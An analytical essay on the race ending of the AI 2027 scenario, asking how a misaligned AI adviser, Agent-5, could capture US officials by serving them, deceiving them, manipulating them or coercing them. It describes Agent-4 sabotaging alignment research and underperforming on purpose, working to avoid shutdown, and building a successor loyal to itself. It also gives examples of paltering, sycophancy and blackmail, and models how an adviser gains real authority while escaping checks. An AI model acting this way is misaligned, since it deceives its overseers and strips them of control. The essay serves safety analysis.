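# Two ways Agent-5 wins over officials in AI 2027: serving their wishes and deceiving them

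## The race ending and how Agent-5 comes to advise officials

*AI 2027* is a scenario, told in dated instalments, of how artificial intelligence might surpass human ability and what companies and governments might do as it happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, and their nonprofit forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. The story branches in late 2027. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI system it has good reason to distrust. That system builds a successor, Agent-5, which becomes the trusted adviser of most senior US officials, and almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030.

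Agent-5 could gain its hold over officials by giving them what they already want, by misleading them, or by a mixture of the two. The plot determines which of these the ending depends on, so this section starts with the plot and how much weight AI 2027 puts on it.

### What kind of forecast it is

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a similar scenario in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the earlier scenario reads in hindsight like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years it covered. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he redrafted the prose of the new scenario. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing.

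*AI 2027* presents the result as a prediction and states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that they hope none of it happens. In July 2026, the group behind the scenario published advice recommending the opposite course. Axios' *First look* reported that the plan called for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040.

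When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was the team's single most likely date, but their median dates were later. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland explained that the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AIs turn out misaligned and how far the government gets involved. It then filled in details that it knew to be individually improbable, such as the AIs' specific goals, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

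AI 2027 says its forecast is much less grounded after 2026. It repeats the warning at October 2027, when it starts guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than the forecasters, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. All of Agent-5's dealings with officials come after that second warning. The race ending is therefore weak evidence that events will go this way, and more useful as a worked example of how an AI adviser could come to power.

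In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures are counted. At 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The scenario places a slightly more demanding milestone in March 2027, so at that pace the delay would be a matter of months. The group considers its section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort as it does in the story. These checks mostly concern capabilities and timing. They provide very little evidence about whether a president would come to trust an AI, since the story does not reach that point until the end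 of 2027.

### The companies, the Spec and the line of agents

OpenBrain, a fictional American company used to avoid singling out a real one, leads its rivals by three to nine months. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, has far fewer chips, but in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and by late summer DeepCent is two months behind. Almost every time characters in the story argue for haste, they cite that gap.

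OpenBrain trains its models to follow the "Spec", a written document of goals, rules and principles, but it cannot look inside a model to see whether the training worked. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that a model might be following the Spec only as a temporary strategy for some other goal, or might be trying to appear to follow it. A model is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended, and the last three models in OpenBrain's line are all misaligned in different ways.

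| System | Appears | Ability | Relation to the Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human; 200,000 copies at work | Misaligned, though not plotting; does what looks good to OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy does AI research better than any human; 300,000 copies | Knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to advance them |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best human genius at AI research, and quick to pass top experts elsewhere; 400,000 copies | None; Agent-4 designed it around a different goal |

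AI 2027 treats "Agent-4", meaning the whole collective of copies, as a single actor, on the grounds that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer internal factions.

### How Agent-5 gets its goal

OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at hard tasks, and a small part of the training is meant to instil honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from those that merely seem honest, so it rewards both. Because perfect honesty does not earn the highest scores, Agent-4 develops whatever drives do. Roughly, these are to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It has almost no concern for what humans want. AI 2027 is especially uncertain about this last point and considers it quite plausible that such a system would care about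 human well-being to some extent.

OpenBrain has given Agent-4 the job of designing the next model, so Agent-4 has no need to escape and does not try. It keeps doing most of its assigned work well, partly out of trained habit and partly because the humans would notice and correct any drop in usefulness. Meanwhile, it works out how to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. This research looks much like research on making the successor loyal to the Spec, so most of it happens in plain view.

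Agent-4 puts off sorting out its own tangled preferences and gives Agent-5 a single goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". This means gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that the Agent-4 collective can keep growing as it likes and work out later what it wants. Agent-5 does not share Agent-4's interest in research problems.

This goal explains why officials matter so much to Agent-4. In late 2027 humans can still switch the system off, and they still decide how much authority it gets. They are both the largest threat to Agent-4 and its quickest source of power. This reasoning doesn't depend much on the specific goals, to which Lifland gave 10% or 20%, because an AI with quite different goals would have much the same reasons to want officials on its side.

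### The memo and the vote

Before Agent-5 exists, OpenBrain catches, or nearly catches, Agent-4 sabotaging alignment research. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their results on some alignment tasks. This would be odd unless the copies had been putting some effort into sabotaging the work. Probes that read a model's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes in copies whose tasks involve neither. The alignment researchers write a memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a weaker, more transparent model. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the probes are known to give false alarms. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that a real company might well have caught nothing.

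In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which supervises the company's AI. Besides misalignment, the White House is worried about jobs and that OpenBrain has become too powerful.

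The worried researchers tell the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that the whole project rests on a system that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government is ready to bomb Chinese datacentres or negotiate a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with extra safety training and better monitoring.

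The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (The slowdown ending branches off here, with the opposite choice.) Some quick fixes remove the warning signs without addressing their cause.

A single changed vote would have produced a tie. Fear of China and ambiguous evidence were enough to decide the outcome without a superhuman persuader in the room. Agent-4 had helped make the evidence ambiguous, though, by deliberately underperforming on the small share of alignment research that might have exposed it.

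In the race ending, Agent-5 then spreads through the government, the armed forces and the economy, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In 2029, under a sham peace deal, a joint successor replaces Agent-5 and its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030, the successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

### The people Agent-5 has to win over

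The Oversight Committee comes first because it can still stop the work. Its members from OpenBrain want to stay ahead and be free to use what they have built. Its government members are there to keep OpenBrain in check, but they also answer to an administration that believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. The majority voted to continue, so it now also has a stake in that decision proving right.

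The President wants to win the arms race without losing votes. AI is deeply unpopular, and by August 2027 his administration is placating voters with job training and unemployment insurance while pointing to a booming stock market. He is also used to relying on advisers who have a stake in his decisions. Early in the year, when staff suggest nationalising OpenBrain, he defers to advisers from the technology industry, who tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

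Cabinet members and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027. They want clear explanations of hard issues, strategies that work, and an edge over rivals, which is what ambitious politicians generally want from staff. Congress seems the hardest to win over, since only two months earlier many legislators, especially in the opposition party, were calling stopping AI their top priority. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think Congress matters least, because it is too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop to stop the company.

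Military chiefs want superiority over China, and they saw early on that AI might help them get it. The officials briefed on Agent-2 in February 2027 cared most about its hacking ability, which the Defense Department judged a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. The military is holding back because it is uneasy about taking humans out of the loop.

Nearly all of these wishes involve China, so an adviser that can credibly promise victory over China has something to offer almost everyone on the list.

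### The President's worry and the meaning of capture

In August 2027, before Agent-4 exists, the White House realizes how fast AI research is moving, and the President is troubled. AI 2027 says that, like all politicians, he is used to people "sucking up to him only to betray him later", and he wonders whether the AIs might be doing the same. He asks whether they are entirely on America's side and whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

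The President cannot tell from Agent-5's good conduct so far whether it is loyal or waiting to betray him, because in either case it would be pleasant and useful in August. Tests of obedience have the same problem, since a system waiting to betray him would have every reason to pass them. OpenBrain cannot settle the matter either. According to AI 2027, its own researchers disagree about what the AIs are really aiming at and have no means of checking.

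The President fears what scholars of regulation call "capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. AI 2027 applies the word to Agent-4, which it describes as trying to subvert and "capture" OpenBrain much as a corporation tries to evade or capture its regulator. It compares Agent-4 to a CEO who complies with the rules only as far as he must and dreams of the day someone cuts the red tape. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the CEO also hires lobbyists to bring that day about, and lawyers to find readings of the law under which he is already complying.

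Capturing a regulator goes further than evading one. A company that hides its emissions has evaded an inspector, who would still fine it if he knew. Once the company has captured the inspectorate, it can count on favourable rulings without hiding each case. For an AI adviser, capture can be defined as a state in which officials keep the formal power to decide, but their decisions reliably serve the adviser's ends. This differs from a coup because the President still signs the orders and the committee still votes. It also requires more than an occasional decision that happens to suit the adviser. Capture does harm only where the adviser's ends differ from the officials', as Agent-5's do from the start. If they shared the same ends, the same habit of agreement would be good staff work, and the two situations could look the same to the President for a long time.

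## Serving, deceiving and the cases in between

Suppose a President lets an AI adviser take over weapons procurement. He might do so because the adviser has already cut the cost of a destroyer by a third, which he had wanted for years, or because it has deceived him into believing that China is building a fleet. He signs the same order and gives the adviser the same authority in both cases, but for different reasons.

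In capture by service, the adviser really fulfils a wish the official already has, and the official gives the adviser more authority in return. In capture by deception, the official holds a false belief that the adviser intends him to hold, and that belief changes what he decides. A single favour or lie isn't enough for either kind of capture.

An adviser serves an official's wish only if the official already had that wish and the adviser actually fulfils it. Otherwise, an adviser could create a demand and take credit for meeting it, for example by frightening a minister with invented cyberattacks and then protecting him from them. If an official only thinks the adviser delivered, he holds a false belief, so his case counts as deception.

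Deception requires intent, because officials can also form false beliefs through honest mistakes. OpenBrain's assurance to the President that its systems are obedient may leave him with a false belief, but if the company believes the assurance, it hasn't deceived him. Whether an AI can intend anything is a hard question, but a modest definition is enough here. An adviser intends to produce a belief if it chooses its words or actions because they will produce that belief, and would choose others if these no longer did.

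We can tell the routes apart in a given case by asking what the official would have done if he had known the truth. If he would have signed the order anyway, the deception made no difference, but if he would have refused, the order depended on the deception, however good the service was. Many cases will be mixed, because the official would have signed only with both the results and the false belief.

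### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Philosophers disagree about what deception is, and some of their disagreements matter for an AI adviser. James Edwin Mahon reviews the proposed definitions in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally make them believe something false, while knowing or believing that it is false.

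The philosopher Thomas Carson widens this definition to include making someone keep a false belief. He also says a deceiver need not think the claim false, as long as he doesn't think it true. In one example, Michael doesn't know what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Mahon is not fully persuaded that this is deception.

Both extensions are useful here. By the time Agent-5 appears, the Oversight Committee has already decided that things are probably fine, so an adviser in its position needs to maintain that belief more than create it. Michael's case resembles that of an adviser that says whatever works and has no view on whether it is true.

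Some philosophers also count stopping someone from learning a truth as deception. Mahon replies that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. His narrower usage suits officials better, because they are ignorant of most of what their staff handle, and if all of that were deception, every adviser would be a deceiver. Hiding a fact still counts as deception when the fact would have corrected a false belief, because hiding it keeps the belief going.

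Lying is narrower than deception. On the most widely accepted definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes to be untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where the man is. A lie that nobody believes also fails to deceive, because deception by definition requires success.

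A person can deceive without lying, or even speaking. Kant's example is a man who packs his bags as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. People can also deceive with a true statement, which philosophers call a palter. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night.

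An AI adviser could palter in the same way. Suppose a senator asks whether it has been in contact with its Chinese counterpart, and it replies that all its outside connections pass through a monitored gateway. This is true, but its messages to the Chinese system went through that gateway too. The senator goes away reassured, and the AI would not have broken a rule against false statements.

### Pleasing an official without serving him

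Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. It is easy to confuse with service because both please the official. If a president wants lower inflation, an adviser serves him by helping to bring it down. A sycophantic adviser tells him that his plan will work even if it won't, which pleases him only until the inflation figures come out.

Agent-3 is the clearest sycophant in *AI 2027*. It passes OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can check its answers, but it still tells users what they want to hear on more philosophical questions. When asked about politics, it repeats the median position of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user thinks otherwise, in which case it agrees with the user.

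Suppose two officials with contradictory views on tariffs each consult Agent-3, and it tells both that they are right. At least one of them has been told something false. Both also come away believing that a very capable system weighed the question and agreed with them, which is false even for an official whose view is correct. This is why sycophancy is usually a form of deception even when the flattering statement is true. It can be harmless when both sides understand the convention, as when the servant in Mahon's entry tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home".

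Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that Agent-3 may not have a view of its own on these questions, which would make it like Michael with the bridge. Its intent is also unclear. They say that, arguably, it knowingly disregards what the researchers want whenever that conflicts with reward. But since it isn't plotting, any deception in its flattery serves no larger plan, and OpenBrain mainly loses a chance to find out how its model is misaligned.

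The sycophancy also makes Agent-3 a worse adviser on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it may tell an executive who already favours a risky strategy that the strategy is sound. By June 2027, OpenBrain consults it on allocating resources and managing relations with the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions.

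An adviser that sought power through service would therefore have a reason to flatter less than Agent-3 does. It would tell the President that his plan won't work and offer one that will. Contradicting him and turning out to be right could also overcome his suspicion of people who suck up to him.

### Wishes and interests

Serving an official means giving him what he wants, which may not be good for him. Suppose a president asks for a decisive military advantage over China. His AI adviser designs and runs automated forces so superior that China backs down without a fight. The president gets what he asked for, but only the adviser can operate his new army.

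This counts as service even though the President probably also wanted to stay in command of his army. An adviser can fulfil one of a person's wishes while defeating another. Whether it has served him depends on the wish for which he grants it authority, which here was to beat China. Defining service by interests instead would be a mistake. Capture by a hostile adviser is bad for the officials, so that definition would rule out the possibility of such an adviser capturing them by serving them.

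Whether the adviser deceived the President also depends on what the President knew. If he asked who would control the forces and got a false answer, the adviser deceived him, and he might have refused had he known the truth. If he understood the arrangement and accepted it because he feared China more, he made a bad bargain but was not deceived. A president who never thought to ask is harder to classify. In Mahon's usage, he is merely ignorant, unless he assumed that his generals would stay in control and the adviser did something to maintain that belief.

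### Deceiving officials about the world and about the adviser

A false belief can be about the world, such as how many missiles China has, or about the adviser, such as whose side it is on. Philosophers of lying make a similar distinction. In one of Mahon's cases, a crime boss named Maximilian suspects that his henchman Alessandro is a police informant. Maximilian tells Alessandro, "There are no informants in my organization," because he wants Alessandro to think his boss believes it. He doesn't expect Alessandro to believe the statement itself, since an informant would know better, so the only deception he intends is about his own beliefs.

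An adviser can deceive officials about its aims, its loyalty and how safe it is, as well as about its beliefs. Deception of this kind affects more decisions than a lie about a single subject, such as missiles. Officials take an adviser's word partly because they believe it is loyal, so if that belief is false, it affects every decision in which they rely on what the adviser tells them.

An adviser could serve officials perfectly and still deceive them about itself. Suppose that for five years one does every task for the Treasury well and answers every question about the economy truthfully and in full. The Treasury Secretary then gives it control of federal payments, which it plans to divert to its own purposes once it has enough control elsewhere. If she asked whether it had aims of its own and it said no, it lied. If she never asked, it may still have deceived her, provided that it did the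 good work partly to make her think it loyal. The work would then be real service but also, like Kant's packed bags, evidence designed to mislead.

An adviser that means an official harm often has to deceive him about itself to gain power, because no sane official would knowingly give power to such an adviser. If this were always true, it would seem to threaten the distinction between serving officials and deceiving them, but there are exceptions. Officials regularly take advice from people whose interests differ from theirs, as the President does when technology executives advise him on whether to nationalise a technology company. They also sometimes go ahead despite a warning, as the Oversight Committee did with Agent-4. And an official may assume that a machine is loyal even if it has done nothing to suggest that it is.

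Even where the objection holds, it matters which false beliefs the decision depended on, because they affect which checks could have prevented it. If the Treasury Secretary's decision depended only on a false belief about the adviser, checking its economic forecasts would not have helped her, since they were all correct. If the President handed over procurement because he believed in a Chinese fleet that didn't exist, better satellite pictures might have stopped him.

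### Manipulation without falsehood

Philosophers also study ways of steering people that are neither force nor honest persuasion, which they usually call manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a means of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. By that description, helping a president win a trade war he already wanted isn't manipulation, but using the win to get him to sign a transfer of authority might be. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires a falsehood, and so whether an adviser that says only true things can be a manipulator.

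Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Pressure clearly doesn't require saying anything untrue. For example, a child can nag a parent for a phone, and a doctor can get a patient to take a drug by making it clear that he will be upset if she refuses.

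The trickery account of manipulation is the one most closely tied to falsehood, but in Noggle's version a manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. An adviser could therefore trick an admiral by sending him so many true reports about one submarine that he neglects the rest of the enemy fleet. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account, but rejects it.

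Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, makes the bolder claim that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. He rejects the view that manipulators always bypass or subvert their target's ability to reason. In his main counterexample, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended. Jacques reasoned well, given what he already believed and valued, and James didn't frighten him, exploit a bias or cloud his judgement.

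If this is manipulation, it must be because of how James came to offer the arguments. In later work that Noggle quotes, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". James chose his arguments to help him inherit. He needed good ones only because Jacques was a careful thinker, and he might have used worse ones on a more gullible cousin.

A misaligned adviser that gives excellent advice to gain authority is much like James. The official is right to follow the advice, but the adviser would give bad advice if that gained it more power. On Gorin's account, capture by service could be manipulative even if the adviser never said anything false about the world.

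There are several ways to resist this conclusion. Noggle points out that there are many notions of reason, such as moral, prudential, objective and subjective, and that it is unclear which of them a manipulator has to interfere with. Gorin himself considers the reply that the job of our rational capacities is to connect us with the reasons we really have. On that view, James did subvert his cousin's reason, since Jacques arguably had no good reason to die. But this reply depends on an outside judgement about what Jacques ought to have valued. In politics, someone would have to settle what a president ought to want before anyone could say whether his adviser had manipulated him.

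A stronger reply is that Gorin's story still contains a falsehood. The philosopher Radim Belohrad, whom Noggle discusses, claims that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones. James presumably lets Jacques think that he is interested in the truth about God. It would be much harder to call this manipulation if James had begun by saying, "I inherit if you find this convincing." The arguments would have been just as good, but Jacques could have asked what his cousin was leaving out and why he was raising the subject at all.

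Noggle objects to such views on the grounds that a nagging teenager is manipulative but makes no secret of what he wants. This is a good objection to hidden intent as a general definition of manipulation, but it helps Gorin less, because his claim is about manipulating people with reasons and nagging works by pressure.

This reply seems right for most cases of political advice. Officials usually assume that an adviser chooses its advice to serve their purposes. An adviser that encourages this assumption when it is false deceives them about itself, even if all of its advice is sound. If they know that the adviser has its own agenda and still find the advice good, it hasn't deceived them. Whether to call the advice manipulation then matters less, because they at least know to look for what the adviser left out.

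### Four invented cases

**A one-sided briefing.** The Energy Secretary asks whether the adviser should run the national grid. It lists five real advantages and leaves out that nobody else would be able to restart the grid after a failure. If he asked for the case in favour, he knows that there is also a case against, and the adviser has not misled him. If he asked for an assessment, he will probably conclude that there is no serious drawback. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, whose definitions appear in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withheld information as deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion. By that standard the adviser has deceived the Secretary about the grid, and if he would otherwise have refused, his decision depends on it. (Economists have modelled how much a listener should infer from what a speaker leaves out.)

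The definitions handle framing less well. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor thinks a scarce treatment would be wasted on his ninety-year-old patient, who is adamant that she wants it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky. She has no false belief about the odds, but she wrongly thinks the choice is hers, when he never intended to give her the treatment. If he had been willing to give it, he would still have steered her with the frame, but it would be hard to name a false belief he had caused. An adviser that influenced people only in this way would fall outside both routes.

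Suppose a committee chairwoman wants a bridge in her district. The adviser finds the money and lines up the votes, and in return she backs a bill that widens the adviser's access to federal databases. Both sides know the terms. This is service, although she grants the authority in return for the bridge and not because she trusts the adviser's judgement. The trade may well be corrupt, and her constituents may come to regret the bill, but nobody has deceived her. It would be deception if the adviser had secured her agreement by falsely claiming that a rival senator was about to block the bridge.

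**A threat of blackmail.** The adviser finds proof that a deputy secretary took bribes and threatens to publish it unless he approves its request. This is coercion, which can produce capture without either deception or service. He isn't deceived, because the threat is real and he believes it. He isn't served either, because serving someone means leaving them better off, by their own wishes, than if the adviser had let them alone. The adviser keeps his secret, as he wishes, but this only spares him a harm that the adviser itself threatened. If the adviser were bluffing about having proof, it would be using both deception and coercion.

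**A prediction can come true because someone believed it.** Suppose the adviser tells the Finance Minister that a large bank will fail within the week. He quietly moves government deposits out of it, other depositors notice, and the bank fails. The adviser knew that the bank would have survived if the minister hadn't reacted. It didn't lie, because it expected the prediction to come true, and the minister correctly believed that the bank would fail. But he also believed that it would fail whatever he did, which was false, and the adviser intended him to believe this. If he would have left the deposits alone had he known the truth, the adviser deceived him about the world, even though its forecast was correct.

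If the adviser had explained that the bank would fail only if the government withdrew its money, the minister could have left the money there. Instead, he will count this forecast as a success when he later reviews the adviser's record to decide how far to trust it.

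## How useful service gives an adviser power over decisions

Suppose an energy minister has to choose among forty proposals for new power lines. She has time to read three, but her adviser has modelled them all and recommends one. She follows the recommendation, and the line opens early and under budget. The next year she reads only one proposal before signing. The year after, she tells the adviser to decide on the smaller lines itself. Each choice was free and sensible, but the adviser now determines which lines the country builds.

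*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. The minister still has formal authority over the broad lines of policy, but the adviser has most of the real authority. This split is common in human organisations. Shareholders have limited control over their board, for instance, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

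In this account, real authority comes from knowing more. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will let it stand if he knows much more than she does and their aims aren't too far apart, because her own choice would probably be worse. He can therefore have real authority without charming, pressuring or deceiving her.

### A worked example

In the model, an official and an adviser face several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. Both can study the projects. The official learns everything about them with probability E and the adviser with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. The official's best project is worth B to her. The adviser's favourite is worth αB to the official on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree.

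If the official knows the projects, she picks her own best one. If only the adviser knows them, she follows its recommendation, and if neither does, she does nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose an official can find her best option alone 20% of the time, and her adviser can always find it. The adviser's own favourite is also her best option 90% of the time and is worth nothing to her otherwise. If her best option is worth B, and she takes the adviser's favourite whenever she can't find that option herself, she can expect 0.2B + 0.8 × 0.9B = 0.92B, or 92% of the possible benefit. Without the adviser, she would expect 0.2B.

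It is therefore rational for her to defer to the adviser, even though she knows that the adviser's goals differ from hers in a tenth of cases. She knows enough to overrule it in 2% of all cases, and in the other 8% she follows advice that goes against her interests. If she refused to follow any advice she couldn't check, she would avoid that 8% but lose the correct advice in the 72% of cases where she couldn't check it.

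### Why the official checks less

In the full model the official decides how hard to study, so her 20% is not fixed as it is in the example. She studies until the burden of a little more study equals (1 − αe)B, which is what she gains by knowing the answer herself. That gain is B without an adviser, since she would otherwise do nothing, but only 0.1B with this adviser, because following its advice would have brought her 0.9B anyway.

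Suppose the burden of study rises with the square of her effort, and she would choose to reach 20% alone but only 2% with the adviser. Her expected benefit falls slightly, from 0.92B to about 0.90B, but she avoids almost all of the burden, which was 0.1B. She is better off overall, but the adviser now gets its way at her expense in nearly 10% of cases instead of 8%.

Good results strengthen this effect. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but a real official has to estimate it, and each success raises her estimate. If she comes to believe that the adviser agrees with her 99% of the time, she will study only 0.2% of cases, which leaves her very few chances to discover that the true figure is 90%. OpenBrain's staff grow less sceptical of Agent-3 in the same way, as its record on short-term decisions improves.

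The adviser also has a reason not to make its work easy to check. In the model, a subordinate will help his superior investigate only if he expects to gain more from her informed choice than from having real authority himself. An adviser that always knows the answer gets its favourite project whenever the official doesn't know enough to overrule it, so it can't gain by informing her. This holds even if the adviser never says anything false, as long as its aims differ at least slightly from hers.

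### How more decisions pass to the adviser

According to Aghion and Tirole, the usual reason for giving a subordinate formal authority is that he works harder if his boss can't overrule him. An AI that always finds the answer doesn't need this encouragement, but in the example the official loses almost nothing by giving it formal authority. After subtracting her effort, she gets 0.901B if she keeps the right to decide and checks 2% of cases, and 0.9B if she gives up the right and stops checking, so the right to overrule the adviser is now worth only 0.001B to her. She might give it up just so that papers don't have to wait for her signature.

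According to a note in *AI 2027*, most people are reluctant at first to let the AI personal assistants of 2025 buy things without their approval, but automatic small purchases become normal as the assistants prove reliable. In November 2027, Agent-5 offers the Oversight Committee help on a much larger scale. With more autonomy, it could optimise power plants and datacentres, develop profitable products and help the military win the arms race. The committee grants it more autonomy in all of these areas.

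An overloaded official is more likely to defer to her adviser. The more activities she oversees, the less time she has to learn about each. An adviser that works at a hundred times human speed would also produce far more proposals for her to review, and that alone could reduce the share she understands.

Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the official can delay a project to investigate it, but she goes without its benefits in the meantime. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the less she investigates, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she approves it without investigating at all. In *AI 2027*, China is only a few months behind, so each week of investigation looks like a serious loss.

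A committee may not check advice any better than a single official. If ten members share the benefit of a good decision equally, each gets only a tenth of what their careful study gains for the group, and may leave the work to the others. But ten people may still find more between them than one. In the model, this depends on how quickly study gets harder for each member as they do more of it. Members with different aims may check more carefully, although a clever subordinate can also play them off against each other.

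By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. This suggests that Agent-5 has real authority but doesn't prove it, because an adviser might propose only what it expects officials to accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn about this kind of self-censorship. They also suggest finding out who benefits from the decisions and whose favour people in the organisation seek.

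### When bad advice can be catastrophic

So far, the worst advice has been useless but harmless. Suppose instead that the official loses L each time she follows advice in the 10% of cases where the adviser wants something different. If she can't check the advice, following it gains her 0.9B − 0.1L on average, while doing nothing gains her zero. She does better by following it as long as L is below 9B.

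| Loss in each bad case | Expected benefit if she defers when she can't check | Expected benefit without the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92B | 0.2B |
| B | 0.84B | 0.2B |
| 9B | 0.2B | 0.2B |
| 100B | −7.08B | 0.2B |
| 1,000B | −79.08B | 0.2B |

A catastrophic loss therefore reverses the conclusion, even though the adviser is right as often as before. If a bad case does 1,000B of harm, deferring is worthwhile only if the adviser agrees with her more than 99.9% of the time. To be 95% confident from its record that fewer than one in a thousand recommendations was bad, she would need about 3,000 good ones in a row, assuming bad cases came at random and at a steady rate. The record would also have to come from similar decisions. Thousands of good recommendations about power lines are little evidence of what the adviser would do with an army, especially if it is making them in order to be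 given one.

A possible loss should also make the official check the adviser more. In the version where effort gets harder as she does more of it, a possible loss of 4B would lead her to study 10% of cases instead of 2%. An official who doesn't realise that a loss is possible will follow the adviser too often and check it too little.

Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the subordinate's favourite project does his superior no harm, but they briefly discuss what happens if it might. The superior can refuse to approve anything until he shows her which project would be harmful. This works only if she can verify what he shows her. She can also develop a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that he still has a reason to show initiative in small ones.

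An official with an AI adviser also seems best off deferring on small matters and checking large ones, but she has to recognise which are large. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains autonomy piece by piece, and letting it run datacentres or advise on factory design may not look like a decision that could be catastrophic.

The President also believes that doing nothing is dangerous. If he thinks that holding back would cause a loss of C, because China would win, he should follow the adviser as long as L is below 9B + 10C. If C is 100B, he could rationally accept a loss of up to 1,009B in each bad case. His fear of China can therefore justify much more deference than the quality of the advice alone would.

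### Lobbying as exchange, persuasion and subsidy

*AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as very good at "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. Whether that is plausible depends on how ordinary lobbying works, and political scientists disagree about this. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) compares two established accounts, lobbying as exchange and lobbying as persuasion, with its own account of lobbying as a subsidy.

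On the exchange account, interest groups trade campaign money for votes or other favours. But neither side can go to court if the other breaks the deal, and the sums are surprisingly small. One careful analysis that Hall and Deardorff discuss estimated that farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the 1990 one. It is also hard to explain on this account why groups give most to legislators who already agree with them, and why public interest groups with no campaign money still get meetings.

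Some evidence supports the exchange account instead. *The Market for Political Influence* cites a 2012 finding by Blanes that former officials earn a premium as lobbyists, which disappears when the politicians they are connected to leave office. This suggests that clients pay more for connections than for expertise. But a lobbyist who helps a politician's office also depends on that relationship, so the finding doesn't rule out a subsidy.

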